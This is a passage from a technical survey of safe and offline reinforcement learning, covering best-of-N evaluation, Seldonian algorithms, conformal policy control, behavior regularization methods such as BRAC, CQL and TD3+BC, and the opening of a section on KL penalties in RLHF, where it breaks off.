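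*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing N from past data. The data contain one response from the original model for each prompt and the response's true reward, such as whether the answer was correct. The paper uses a form of importance sampling to estimate the average reward for other values of N.

Importance sampling normally requires the probability of each response, which many commercial models do not reveal. Schweisthal and colleagues get around this by using the response's rank. If a response scores higher than a share F of the model's other responses to the same prompt, and exact repeats are rare, its weight is approximately

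w = N · F^(N−1)

For N = 8, a response that beats 90% of the others has a weight of about 3.8, while one that beats half of them has a weight of about 0.06. The company can estimate F by sampling more responses and scoring them. The full method also uses predicted rewards to reduce noise and corrects the predictions with the true rewards in the data.

For each candidate N, the rule calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the original model. It chooses the N with the highest bound if that bound is positive, and otherwise stays with N = 1. The bounds account for the company comparing several values of N on the same data. In the limit of a large dataset, the probability that the selected N is no worse than the original model is at least the chosen confidence level, but this guarantee is only approximate for a finite dataset.

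Estimates become less precise as N increases. With N = 256, over 90% of the weight falls on the top 1% of responses, and few of these are in the data. In a simulation, the average width of the 95% confidence interval rose from 0.05 at N = 8 to 0.46 at N = 256.

The researchers also tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three language models and two scoring programs. When a weak scoring program rated the answers of a fairly strong model, the rule led to fewer harmful choices of N than picking the N with the highest estimated reward, and both did much better than always using N = 256.

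Here the method can catch errors in the scoring program because it measures improvement with a separate reward, the correctness of the answer. If a company measured improvement by customer ratings instead, the method would not protect it against errors in the ratings. If customers preferred confident wrong answers, the rule could lead the company to choose a larger N and make the answers less accurate.

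## Seldonian algorithms: limits on named harms

Because safe policy improvement protects only the return, a new policy can meet the guarantee and still cause more of a particular harm than the old one. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed that users name the harms they want to avoid and set a separate limit on each. They called algorithms that respect such limits Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, the character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who forecasts society's future in probabilities. A revised version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, appeared in *Science* in 2019.

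### Why the limit applies to the algorithm

The user describes each harm with a function gᵢ, which is above zero for any solution that does too much of that harm. A solution is whatever the algorithm produces, such as a policy or a formula for predicting grades. The user also chooses δᵢ, the highest acceptable probability of getting a solution that breaks the limit. If D is the data and a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns, the designer looks for the algorithm that performs best while satisfying

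Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i

Suppose a hospital wants a tumor classifier that calls a malignant tumor benign at most 0.1% of the time. Setting δ = 0.05 limits how often the algorithm returns a classifier that exceeds this error rate. If the hospital could repeat the whole process with many fresh datasets, this would happen at most 5% of the time.

The 95% probability applies to the algorithm rather than to the classifier it returns, because the dataset varies and the algorithm's choice of classifier varies with it. A given classifier either exceeds the 0.1% limit or it doesn't, so the probability that it is safe is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which.

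The limit has to cover the search for a solution as well as the solution returned. Accepting any solution that passes a safety test at 95% confidence is not enough when there are many to choose from. Suppose 100 solutions are all harmful, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If these chances were independent, at least one harmful solution would pass in 99.4% of datasets, and an algorithm that searched all 100 could return it.

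The probability guarantee applies to each limit separately. With two limits and δ = 0.05 for both, the chance of breaking at least one could be as high as 10%. A user who needs both to hold at once can combine them into a single function. Setting δ to zero would not work because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all, as UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* explains.

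### The safety test

Most Seldonian algorithms follow the same procedure:

1. Split the data into two parts. In the first example that Thomas and colleagues give, one part has 20% of the data and the other 80%.
2. Use the smaller part to choose a candidate, the solution with the best estimated performance among those that seem likely to pass the test.
3. Use the larger part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the harm the candidate does.
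4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The data are split because a candidate may look safe on the first part by luck, and the search favors lucky candidates. The safety test uses the second part, which played no role in choosing the candidate. The guarantee would no longer hold if a user kept testing new candidates on the second part until one passed.

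Suppose the second part contains 79 trials of the candidate, and none of them led to harm. If the true rate of harm were p, the chance of 79 harmless trials would be (1 − p)⁷⁹. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/79) ≈ 0.037

If the true rate of harm were above 3.7%, a record of 79 trials without harm would be less than 5% likely, so 3.7% is the 95% upper bound. The candidate passes if the user has set a limit of 5% but fails if the limit is 2%. It may well be harmless, but passing a 2% limit requires at least 149 trials without harm. If one of the 79 trials had been harmful, the bound would rise to about 5.9% and the candidate would fail the 5% limit too.

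This calculation works for harms that either happen or don't. For measurements within a known range b, Thomas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the upper bound at

average + b · √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of measurements. Like other concentration inequalities, it is cautious. For the 79 clean trials it gives a bound of 13.8%, and passing the 5% limit would take 600 clean trials.

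Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on an approximate bound, such as one from Student's t-test. The approximation can be poor for rare harms. The 79 clean trials contain no variation, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero and the candidate passes any limit. A candidate that does harm 2.5% of the time has a 14% chance of producing 79 clean trials and so passing a 2% limit, although the user asked for at most a 5% chance of such an error.

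### The current policy as the standard

A Seldonian algorithm doesn't need a reference policy. The user can set a fixed limit, such as 0.1% missed tumors. But in the reinforcement learning version, Thomas and colleagues compare the new policy with the one that collected the data:

g(π) = H(π) − H(π₀)

Here H is the expected harm. The new policy π passes if it does no more harm than the current policy π₀. If the user defines harm as lost reward, this test is safe policy improvement with ζ = 0. Thomas and colleagues therefore describe high-confidence policy improvement and SPIBB as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian methods that allow only one definition of harm.

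The current policy also serves as the fallback when the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The framework counts this answer as satisfying every limit, which is reasonable if the limit is "no worse than now", but less so if the limit is fixed, because the current policy may already exceed it. If a university's admissions formula underrates women and the algorithm finds no acceptable replacement, the old formula stays in place and the guarantee still holds. Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not be usable when there is no existing policy and somebody has to make a decision.

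### The insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, while too much can cause hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. Severe hypoglycemia can triple a patient's risk of dying within five years. The usual formula is

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

CF and CR are personal settings that a doctor estimates and then adjusts every three to six months. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrates, a CR of 10 adds 6 units of insulin, and a CR of 8.5 adds about 7.1.

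Thomas and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could safely adjust these settings for one simulated patient. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each day, the doctor's policy was to draw CR at random between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. The lowest values of CR caused frequent hypoglycemia. The algorithm could replace these ranges with any of 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area.

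The reward penalized low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar. The user separately required, with δ = 0.05, that the new ranges not lead to more hypoglycemia than the doctor's.

With only 27 candidates, the algorithm could test all of them on the same days instead of splitting the data. It made each test stricter by dividing the 5% error probability among 28 confidence bounds, one for each candidate and one for the doctor's policy, which left about 0.18% for each bound. It used importance sampling to compute the estimates for the new ranges and returned the passing range with the highest estimated reward.

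The researchers compared the Seldonian algorithm with the same algorithm without the limit, averaging the results over 200 trials. With little data, the version without the limit often chose ranges that increased hypoglycemia, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. It needed about 75 days of data to avoid this at least 95% of the time. The Seldonian algorithm did not increase hypoglycemia in any trial. It found an improvement sometimes after one month, often after 100 to 150 days, and almost always after six months. The guarantee therefore delayed improvement by one or two months, during which the patient usually stayed on the doctor's settings.

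Thomas and colleagues argue that the doctor's ranges were not the main reason the Seldonian algorithm was safe, since the unlimited algorithm had to stay within the same ranges and still often made the patient worse off. The Seldonian algorithm's perfect record depended on a model of a similar patient, which made the estimates less noisy. Without this model, the algorithm sometimes increased hypoglycemia, though in well under 5% of trials. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the delay would vary between patients.

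### The grade-prediction experiment

The fairness experiment used data on 43,303 Brazilian students. The algorithms predicted each student's average grade in the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. The harm was a gap between the average prediction errors for men and women. An algorithm could predict higher grades for one group if that group did get higher grades, but it could not systematically overrate one group relative to the other by more than 0.05 grade points. Again, δ was 0.05.

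| Method | Gap in average error (negative means women underrated relative to men) |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression, weak penalty on the gap (λ = 0.1) | −0.26 |
| Linear regression, stronger penalty (λ = 1) | −0.04 |
| Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Seldonian regression with the stronger penalty | 0.00 |

The Seldonian versions had slightly larger squared errors overall, since the most accurate formula was not the fairest one.

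An ordinary penalty could also close the gap, but only at the right strength, which a user would not know in advance. In a simulated hiring task, Thomas and colleagues found that reducing the average gap to 0.1 required a penalty weight, λ, of about 4.9. Half that weight left the gap too large, and double made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. They argue that a limit of 0.05 grade points is easier to choose because users understand its units.

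The researchers trained each method 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. Any two of these training sets are almost identical, so the results are weak evidence of how often the algorithm would fail on a fresh dataset, which is what δ limits. Thomas and colleagues got better evidence from a later experiment, in which they ran 250 trials with varying amounts of data. The algorithms had to predict whether a student's average would be above 3.0, and were tested under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms stayed within the 5% failure limit for all five, while two other methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair results under at least one.

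*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the procedure to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses one part of the data to choose a candidate model and the other to calculate an upper bound on the model's harm. It returns the model only if that bound is within the limit.

### Unnamed harms, changed conditions and missing solutions

The Seldonian framework is for users who know what they want to avoid but have no practical way to tell the algorithm. It protects only against harms that somebody has thought of and can measure. Thomas and colleagues do not claim to prevent undesirable behavior that the user never considered, which is the gap side-effect penalties try to cover.

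Naming a harm can be fairly easy. In the insulin case, a medical researcher could look at past blood sugar readings and mark those that were too low, without knowing which settings had caused them. For the yes-or-no grade predictions, users could type a formula, such as UMass Amherst's example requiring that the rates at which the algorithm wrongly rejects men and women differ by at most 0.1. But the guarantee covers only the quantity in the formula, so a classifier with equal rates for men and women could still treat older applicants badly.

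The guarantee also assumes that the data come from the same conditions in which people will use the solution. If a hospital tests a dosing policy on adults and then uses it on children, the confidence bound no longer applies. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two extensions that Thomas co-wrote. One forecasts how a changing environment will develop, and the other allows for a different mix of people after deployment. Both replace the original assumption with a weaker one about how conditions change.

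Strict limits can keep an algorithm from returning any solution until it has a lot of data. In the simulated hiring task, with a permitted gap of 0.1, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 examples before it returned a solution more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 1,500 and still kept its failure rate below 5% over 2,000 trials. Thomas and colleagues prefer the t-test as a compromise, and argue that a shortage of data does not justify going back to methods with no guarantee.

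Sometimes more data would not help. In the same hiring task, no formula can give both groups similar average predictions and similar average errors, because the groups differ in average ability. A user who demands both should get "No Solution Found", which Thomas and colleagues regard as a useful answer. But the user cannot tell from this answer whether the demand was impossible or there was too little data.

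### Conformal Policy Control

The safety test accepts or rejects a candidate as it stands. Prinster and colleagues instead pull an unsafe candidate back toward a safe reference policy until its estimated risk is acceptable. They start with a reference policy π₀ whose expected loss is at most α, the user's risk tolerance, and a new policy that somebody has optimized for reward. The policy they deploy is

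π_β(a|s) ∝ min( π_new(a|s), β · π₀(a|s) )

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. A very small β gives the reference policy, and a large enough β gives the new one.

The robot from earlier has a reference policy that squeezes past the vase 1% of the time and a new policy that does so half the time. With β = 10, the formula caps squeezing past at 0.1 and leaves going around at 0.5. After rescaling, the robot squeezes past 16.7% of the time. If squeezing past breaks the vase one time in five, the robot breaks it on 3.3% of trips, compared with 10% under the uncapped new policy.

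In practice nobody knows how often the vase would break, so the method uses trips made under the reference policy to estimate the risk by importance sampling. It adds one imaginary trip with the worst possible outcome and the largest possible weight, to allow for the unknown next trip. It starts with a small β and raises it until the weighted risk would exceed α.

Suppose there are 100 recorded trips, the robot squeezed past once, and nothing broke. At β = 10, the weights of the recorded trips add up to 100 and the imaginary trip has a weight of 16.7, so the estimated risk is 16.7/116.7, or 14%. If the tolerance is 5%, the method would stop at a β of about 2.8, and the robot would squeeze past about 5% of the time. One harmless example is weak evidence, so the policy changes only a little. More trips without damage would allow a larger β.

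Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one data point were different. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute when there have been several rounds of updates, so the practical algorithm approximates them.

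Conformal methods are statistical methods that use past data to set a threshold with a guarantee for finite samples. Here the guarantee holds on average over possible datasets and later decisions. Neither this guarantee nor the Seldonian one implies the other. If we ignore ε, a tolerance of 5% would allow a method that produces a 2% risk with nine datasets out of ten and a 32% risk with the tenth. A Seldonian algorithm with a 5% limit on harm and δ = 0.05 could exceed the limit with at most one dataset in twenty, but the policy it returned in those cases could always do harm, and the algorithm's average risk could then be almost 10%.

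In the insulin experiment, the doctor's policy served only as the standard of comparison, so there was no limit on how much hypoglycemia it could cause. Conformal Policy Control, by contrast, needs a reference policy that already meets the user's tolerance. The method also requires the probability of each action under each policy, and the situations the agent faces must stay similar to those in the data.

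In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial task that imitates the design of biological molecules. A sequence that broke the task's rules counted as a loss. Without control, over 80% of the model's proposals soon broke them. The method kept the rate near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such high tolerances make sense when a failure wastes only one evaluation. For a tolerance of 1% or less, the imaginary worst case alone means the method needs at least 99 recorded decisions before it can confirm even the reference policy as safe, and many more before it can allow a substantial change.

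## Behavior regularization: staying near the data

Designers use the safety tests described so far to decide whether to accept a new policy. Behavior regularization applies earlier, while the agent is learning from a fixed dataset. It keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data, so the agent does not act on mistakes in its value estimates.

### Extrapolation error

Most offline methods learn Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, the basic method, each recorded step moves the estimate toward a target:

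target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because one estimate is built on another. (The word has a different meaning in SPIBB.)

Suppose a robot goes from the hall to a doorway, where it has four possible actions:

| Action in the doorway | Examples in the data | True value | Estimate |
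|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Many | 6 | 6 |
| Left | Many | 5 | 5 |
| Right | None | 4 | 0 |
| Reverse | None | 4 | 8 |

The two errors cancel on average, but the maximum selects the overestimate. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for reaching the doorway, the target for the hall is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, when it should be 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. One step further back, the estimate is 6.5 instead of 4.9. More examples of the robot crossing the hall would not help, because the error comes from an action in the doorway that nobody recorded. If the robot follows its estimates, it reverses and gets 4 instead of 6.

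*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) bounds how errors spread. The error after each round of updates is at most the new error from that round plus the discount factor γ times the largest expected error at the next state. If each round adds at most 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the total can reach 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

An agent that could act in the world would try reversing, get 4 and correct its estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) notes that overestimates can even help such an agent, because they lead it to explore. An offline agent can't test its estimates, so the overestimates remain. The paper calls this problem extrapolation error and gives three causes. The data may lack an action, they may contain too few examples to show how often each outcome occurs, or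 the network may have trained mostly on situations that the new policy rarely meets.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents to control a simulated hopping robot with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. When they trained an agent on an expert's data, it soon took actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit. Kumar and colleagues also found that ordinary learning failed on expert data, however much of it there was, but often did well on data from a random policy. Random data contain every kind of action, so the agent has to estimate few values without relevant data.

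### Penalties on the policy and on the value target

Wu and colleagues brought several existing methods into one framework, behavior regularized actor-critic (BRAC). In an actor-critic method, one network (the critic) estimates Q and another (the actor) learns to choose actions with high estimates. The actor is useful when actions are continuous, such as the forces of a robot's motors, because the agent cannot check every action to find the one with the highest estimate.

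The reference is the behavior policy π_b, the frequency of each action in each state of the dataset. It may not match the behavior of anyone who collected the data. If one person always steers left around a vase and another always steers right, π_b steers each way half the time. Wu and colleagues call a model fitted to these frequencies the cloned policy.

The simpler version of BRAC puts the penalty on the actor alone, which maximizes

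E( Q(s, a) ) − α · D(π, π_b)

where D is a divergence and α is the strength of the penalty. The other version also subtracts the penalty from the critic's target:

target = r + γ · ( Q(s′, a′) − α · D(π, π_b at s′) )

Suppose the cloned policy goes forward in the doorway 60% of the time and reverses 1% of the time. With KL as the divergence and α = 1, always reversing scores 8 − ln 100 ≈ 3.4 and always going forward scores 6 − ln(1/0.6) ≈ 5.5, so the actor's objective favors going forward. With α = 0.1, the scores are about 7.5 and 5.9, so the objective still favors reversing. If α = 1 and the actor always goes forward, penalizing only the actor leaves the target for the hall at 5.4. Including the penalty in the target as well lowers the target to about 4.9, because it then also counts the penalty for later departures from the data.

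A penalty on the actor does not correct the critic. If the estimate for reversing rose to 20, reversing would score 15.4 even with α = 1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues, 2021) argues that extrapolated values can overwhelm the penalty in this way. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, the critic's estimates can keep rising even when the policy stays close to the data. To prevent this, it limits how steeply these estimates can change as actions move away from the data.

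### Wu and colleagues' comparison

In 2019, Wu and colleagues compared the design choices on four simulated robots, using five million-step datasets for each robot. A partly trained policy produced the data, in most cases with added noise. They tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths for each version on each robot.

| Design choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed or automatically adjusted α | Fixed was slightly better |
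| One, two or four critics | One sometimes failed, and four were barely better than two |
| The lower of two estimates, or a mix of the lower and the higher | The lower was slightly better, except for one robot |
| Penalty on the actor only, or on the target too | Both together were usually slightly better, but more sensitive to settings |
| Four divergence penalties, two of them based on KL | None was consistently best |

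Without any penalty, learning worked for only one of the four robots. Behavior cloning, which simply imitates the data, never beat the partly trained policy. Most of the more complicated techniques in earlier methods proved unnecessary, but the learning rate and the penalty strength mattered a great deal. The researchers chose both by running the policies in the simulator, which a designer with only a dataset cannot do. They also found that the critic's own estimates could not identify the best settings.

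### Matching probabilities or staying within the support

The support of a behavior policy is the set of actions it takes with more than negligible probability. Suppose the data come from a policy that picks among four actions uniformly at random. A policy that always chooses the best action has a KL divergence of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 from that behavior policy, so a strong KL penalty would keep the agent acting almost at random, even though the best action can be identified from the data. A limit on support would let the agent choose that action every time and would rule out only actions missing from the data.

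BEAR, the method of Kumar and colleagues, aims for this second kind of limit. Their theorem bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ γ · C · e / (1 − γ)² + b / (1 − γ)

Here e is the error in the value updates, C grows as the permitted policies lead further from the data, and b is the loss from excluding better policies. Allowing more policies raises C and lowers b. A limit on support is meant to keep C small without forcing the agent to copy the exact frequencies in the data.

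In practice, BEAR uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of sampled actions using the similarities within each set and between the sets. With four or five samples, MMD behaves roughly like a test of support. BEAR learned well from random, mediocre and near-optimal data. Ordinary learning failed on near-optimal data, and BCQ, an earlier method from Fujimoto and colleagues, failed on random data because it stayed too close to imitation. Replacing MMD with KL made BEAR worse on mediocre data.

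Wu and colleagues could not confirm this advantage. KL did about as well as MMD in their tests, and two penalties designed specifically for support brought no clear benefit. They suggest that noise in their data mostly led the robots into different states rather than providing many different actions in the same state. The distinction might matter more in problems with few states.

MMD can also favor actions that fall in the gap between two groups in the data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, 30% of the recorded actions lie around −2 and 70% around +2. The learned policy can only produce a single bell curve, and its MMD is lowest when the curve is near zero, where there is little data. If −2 and +2 mean steering left and right around a vase, zero means driving into it. By contrast, a policy that copies the larger group exactly has a KL divergence from the data of only ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36.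 On two datasets that combined a mediocre policy with an expert one, the version with MMD did no better than cloning, and the version with KL did far better. MMD is therefore an unreliable way to limit support, though the argument for limiting it is sound.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the caution to the values and leave the actor without a penalty. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) trains the critic to minimize its usual error plus

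α · ( average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions )

This lowers the estimates for actions the policy favors and raises those for actions in the data. In a small problem where the critic can store each value separately, the result for one update is

Q(s, a) = target − α · ( π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1 )

Suppose the data now contain a few lucky examples of reversing, 1% of all actions in the doorway, and the target for reversing is still 8. The policy reverses half the time, 50 times as often as in the data, and goes forward the other half. With α = 0.1, the estimate for reversing falls by 0.1 × (50 − 1) = 4.9, to 3.1. The estimate for going forward, which makes up 60% of the data, rises slightly, to 6.02. The policy therefore shifts toward going forward. CQL does not need a cloned policy because it compares the policy with the recorded actions directly.

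*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the reduction, averaged over the policy's actions, is α times the chi-squared divergence. Kumar and colleagues proved that CQL in effect maximizes the return in the environment estimated from the data, minus a penalty of this form. CQL is therefore also a form of behavior regularization, and it penalizes rare actions much more heavily than KL does.

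They also proved that, if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy as a whole does not exceed its true value. Individual estimates can still be too high, like the 6.02 above. An earlier version of the formula prevented any estimate from being too high, but it was more pessimistic than necessary, since the agent only needs a cautious estimate for the policy it will follow.

### TD3+BC

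Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest change that would make an ordinary algorithm work offline. They started from TD3, an actor-critic method that uses the lower of two critics' estimates, and had the actor maximize

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − ( π(s) − a )²

where a is the recorded action and π(s) is the actor's choice. The squared difference is the behavior-cloning (BC) term. TD3+BC also rescales the Q-values, so that the same λ suits tasks with large and small returns, and normalizes the descriptions of states. It matched the best methods of the time and more than halved the computing time. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its value for teaching is that it puts the central trade-off of offline learning in one line.

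The squared difference has the same problem as MMD when the actions form two groups. If 30% of the recorded actions are at −2 and 70% are at +2, the cloning term is smallest at 0.8, which is in neither group. The average squared difference is 3.36 at 0.8 and 4.8 at +2, so the λ-weighted value of steering properly at +2 must exceed that of 0.8 by at least 1.44 before the actor chooses it.

Fujimoto and Gu also ran each finished policy ten times and found that the worst episode was often far below the average, even when the average was good. Policies trained by TD3 with access to the simulator were much steadier. The actor in TD3+BC is deterministic, so randomness in its choices cannot explain the difference. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that small departures take the agent into states the data do not cover.

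### Poor and mixed data

Staying near the data is most useful when the data are good. Zhang and colleagues compared average scores on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Half of the twelve datasets each came from a single random or mediocre policy. The others combined mediocre and expert data or recorded an agent's whole learning history.

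| Method | One policy | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 14.2 | 35.9 |
| BEAR | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| BRAC, penalty on the actor | 31.5 | 28.1 |
| BRAC, penalty on the target too | 34.0 | 28.9 |
| CQL | 39.1 | 65.6 |
| BRAC+ | 34.9 | 76.3 |

On mixed data, both versions of BRAC did worse than plain cloning. Copying poor actions from the data cannot fully explain this. On a half-expert dataset for the hopping robot, cloning scored 111.9, while the two versions of BRAC scored 1.9 and 0.8, far below either of the policies they were supposed to stay near. Zhang and colleagues attribute BRAC+'s improvement over BRAC to a less noisy estimate of KL.

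Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the reference more directly in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each of four datasets, they cloned one policy from the best 5% of the recorded trajectories, one from the middle 5% and one from the worst 5%. They then trained agents using TD3 with a penalty for departing from one of these policies. On every dataset, the agents that stayed near the best reference did better than those that stayed near the worst. Each agent did at least about as well as its own reference, so a poor reference limited the agent without preventing all improvement.

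Keeping only the best trajectories does not always solve the problem. In a maze, one trajectory may go from the entrance to the middle, and another from the middle to the exit. Neither is worth imitating as a whole, but an agent can combine them. *Expert or not?* (2025) gives this as a reason to use offline reinforcement learning instead of cloning when a dataset mixes expert and irrelevant behavior. In two medium-sized D4RL mazes, cloning scored 0, TD3+BC scored 3.0 and 10.6, and CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7.

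CQL also has limits. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert and random data for two robots and found that CQL performed worse as the share of random data grew.

### State-dependent penalties

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, vary the strength of the penalty from state to state. They multiply α by

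d_b(s) / d_π(s)

where d_b(s) and d_π(s) are the shares of discounted time that the behavior policy and the new policy spend in state s. If the data spend 10% of the time in a state and the new policy spends 20%, the penalty is halved. If the new policy spends only 1% there, the penalty is ten times as strong.

The critic in this method learns the value of the behavior policy, using the next action in the data instead of one chosen by the new policy. Its targets therefore do not include overestimated values for actions missing from the data. The method averaged 76.4 across 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 66.5 for CQL and about 25 for both versions of BRAC. Its results also varied less between episodes.

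Xu and colleagues say the changing penalty gives the agent more freedom in states where confidence is high, but the ratio does not measure confidence. If the data spend 0.1% of the time in a state and the new policy spends 10%, the penalty falls to a hundredth of its usual strength, even though few data support a departure. The experiments also don't show that the ratio alone caused the improvement. Scores fell when the researchers removed it, but training also became less stable when the critic learned the new policy's values instead.

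### Moving the reference

Hu and colleagues keep the penalty but improve the reference. Their method, conservative policy iteration (CPI), starts with the behavior policy as the reference. It estimates that policy's values, finds a better policy under a KL penalty, and makes the result the next reference. If a good action appears 1% of the time in the data and each round triples its odds, its probability reaches about 71% after five rounds. An action with zero probability stays at zero, because giving it any probability would make the KL divergence infinite. The policy can move far from the action frequencies in the data while still choosing only actions that appear there.

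With exact values and a finite number of states and actions, Hu and colleagues proved that CPI approaches the best policy that uses only actions in the data. After t rounds, the shortfall is at most

√( 2 · ln|A| / t ) / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this bound falls to 1 only after about 28,000 rounds, so it says little about how quickly the method works in practice.

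With neural networks, CPI failed when the researchers used only the moving reference, because imperfect updates gradually took the policy out of the data's support. They therefore split the penalty between the moving reference and the original behavior policy, usually giving the moving reference 50% or 70% of the weight. CPI averaged 76.6 across 23 D4RL datasets, compared with 51.5 for TD3+BC. In one maze, CPI scored 82.4 and TD3+BC scored 3.0.

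Another version trains two policies and uses the one with the higher estimated value as the reference, which raised the average to 78.4. Choosing between them relies on the same kind of estimate that causes extrapolation error, so a designer still needs the penalty toward the original data. Hu and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty worked better when the data were better, but that finding is hard to apply when the quality of the data is unknown.

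### Expressive policies

Recent work has focused on better models of the behavior policy. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that simple models are no longer enough for complex data. A single bell curve, for example, cannot represent a policy that steers left or right but never straight ahead. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps, can represent such a policy.

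Flow matching does this by learning the direction in which to move the noise. If the noise is −1 and the recorded action is 2, the network learns a velocity of 3 at the halfway point, 0.5. Averaged over many pairs, these velocities carry random starting points to the different groups of actions in the data. A flow model can also calculate how likely an action is under the behavior policy, and *Flow Actor-Critic* uses this likelihood in training.

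The penalty is still in common use. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls behavior-regularized actor-critic methods among the simplest and most effective, and notes that diffusion-based methods widely adopt them. Its method generates an action in a single step, because training through a long chain of denoising steps is slow. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) regularizes both the actor and the critic, as the second version of BRAC does, without running the flow model step by step.

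A more accurate model of a poor behavior policy still reproduces its faults. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists modeling complex data and avoiding the behavior policy's faults as separate challenges. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) examines whether a frozen behavior model is still a useful reference at a later stage, when the agent can practice in the environment but the original data are gone.

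### The difference from safe policy improvement

Behavior regularization can use the same dataset and even the same reference as safe policy improvement, which is meant to avoid a policy worse than the old one. But behavior regularization is meant to find a good policy, usually without checking that it beats the old one. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that, with data from a single behavior policy, the existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy.

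Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simple form of BCQ does at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the data, provided that actions have no random outcomes and the agent can store each value exactly. CQL has a guarantee of the same form as SPIBB's, with a margin ζ that shrinks as the data grow. But CQL does not calculate ζ or fall back on the old policy when ζ is too large. Its guarantee also covers an idealized version of the algorithm, not the neural networks used in the experiments.

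A designer who needs assurance can train a policy with behavior regularization and then test it with high-confidence policy improvement on data held back from training. This leaves less data to learn from, and the test may reject a better policy. The test would also have to cover the choice of α.

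## The KL penalty to a reference model in RLHF

Unlike an offline agent, a language model in RLHF can write new responses throughout training, so it isn't limited to a fixed dataset. But its reward model can be as wrong about unfamiliar responses as an offline agent's value estimates are about actions missing from its dataset. The usual remedy is also similar, a KL penalty that discourages the language model from diverging from a frozen reference model.

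### From melodies to summaries

The method predates large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network to predict the next note of a melody and then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of music theory. The rules describe only part of what makes a melody good, so the researchers did not want the network to forget what it had learned from real music. They kept a fixed copy of the original network and maximized, at each note,

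r/c + ln p(a|s) − ln π(a|s)

Here r is the reward for following the rules, c sets how much that reward counts, p is the frozen copy's probability for the note, and π is the new network's. On average, the last two terms equal minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy. The term −ln π also rewards variety, because without it the best policy would always choose the highest-scoring note.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four texts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model was trained on

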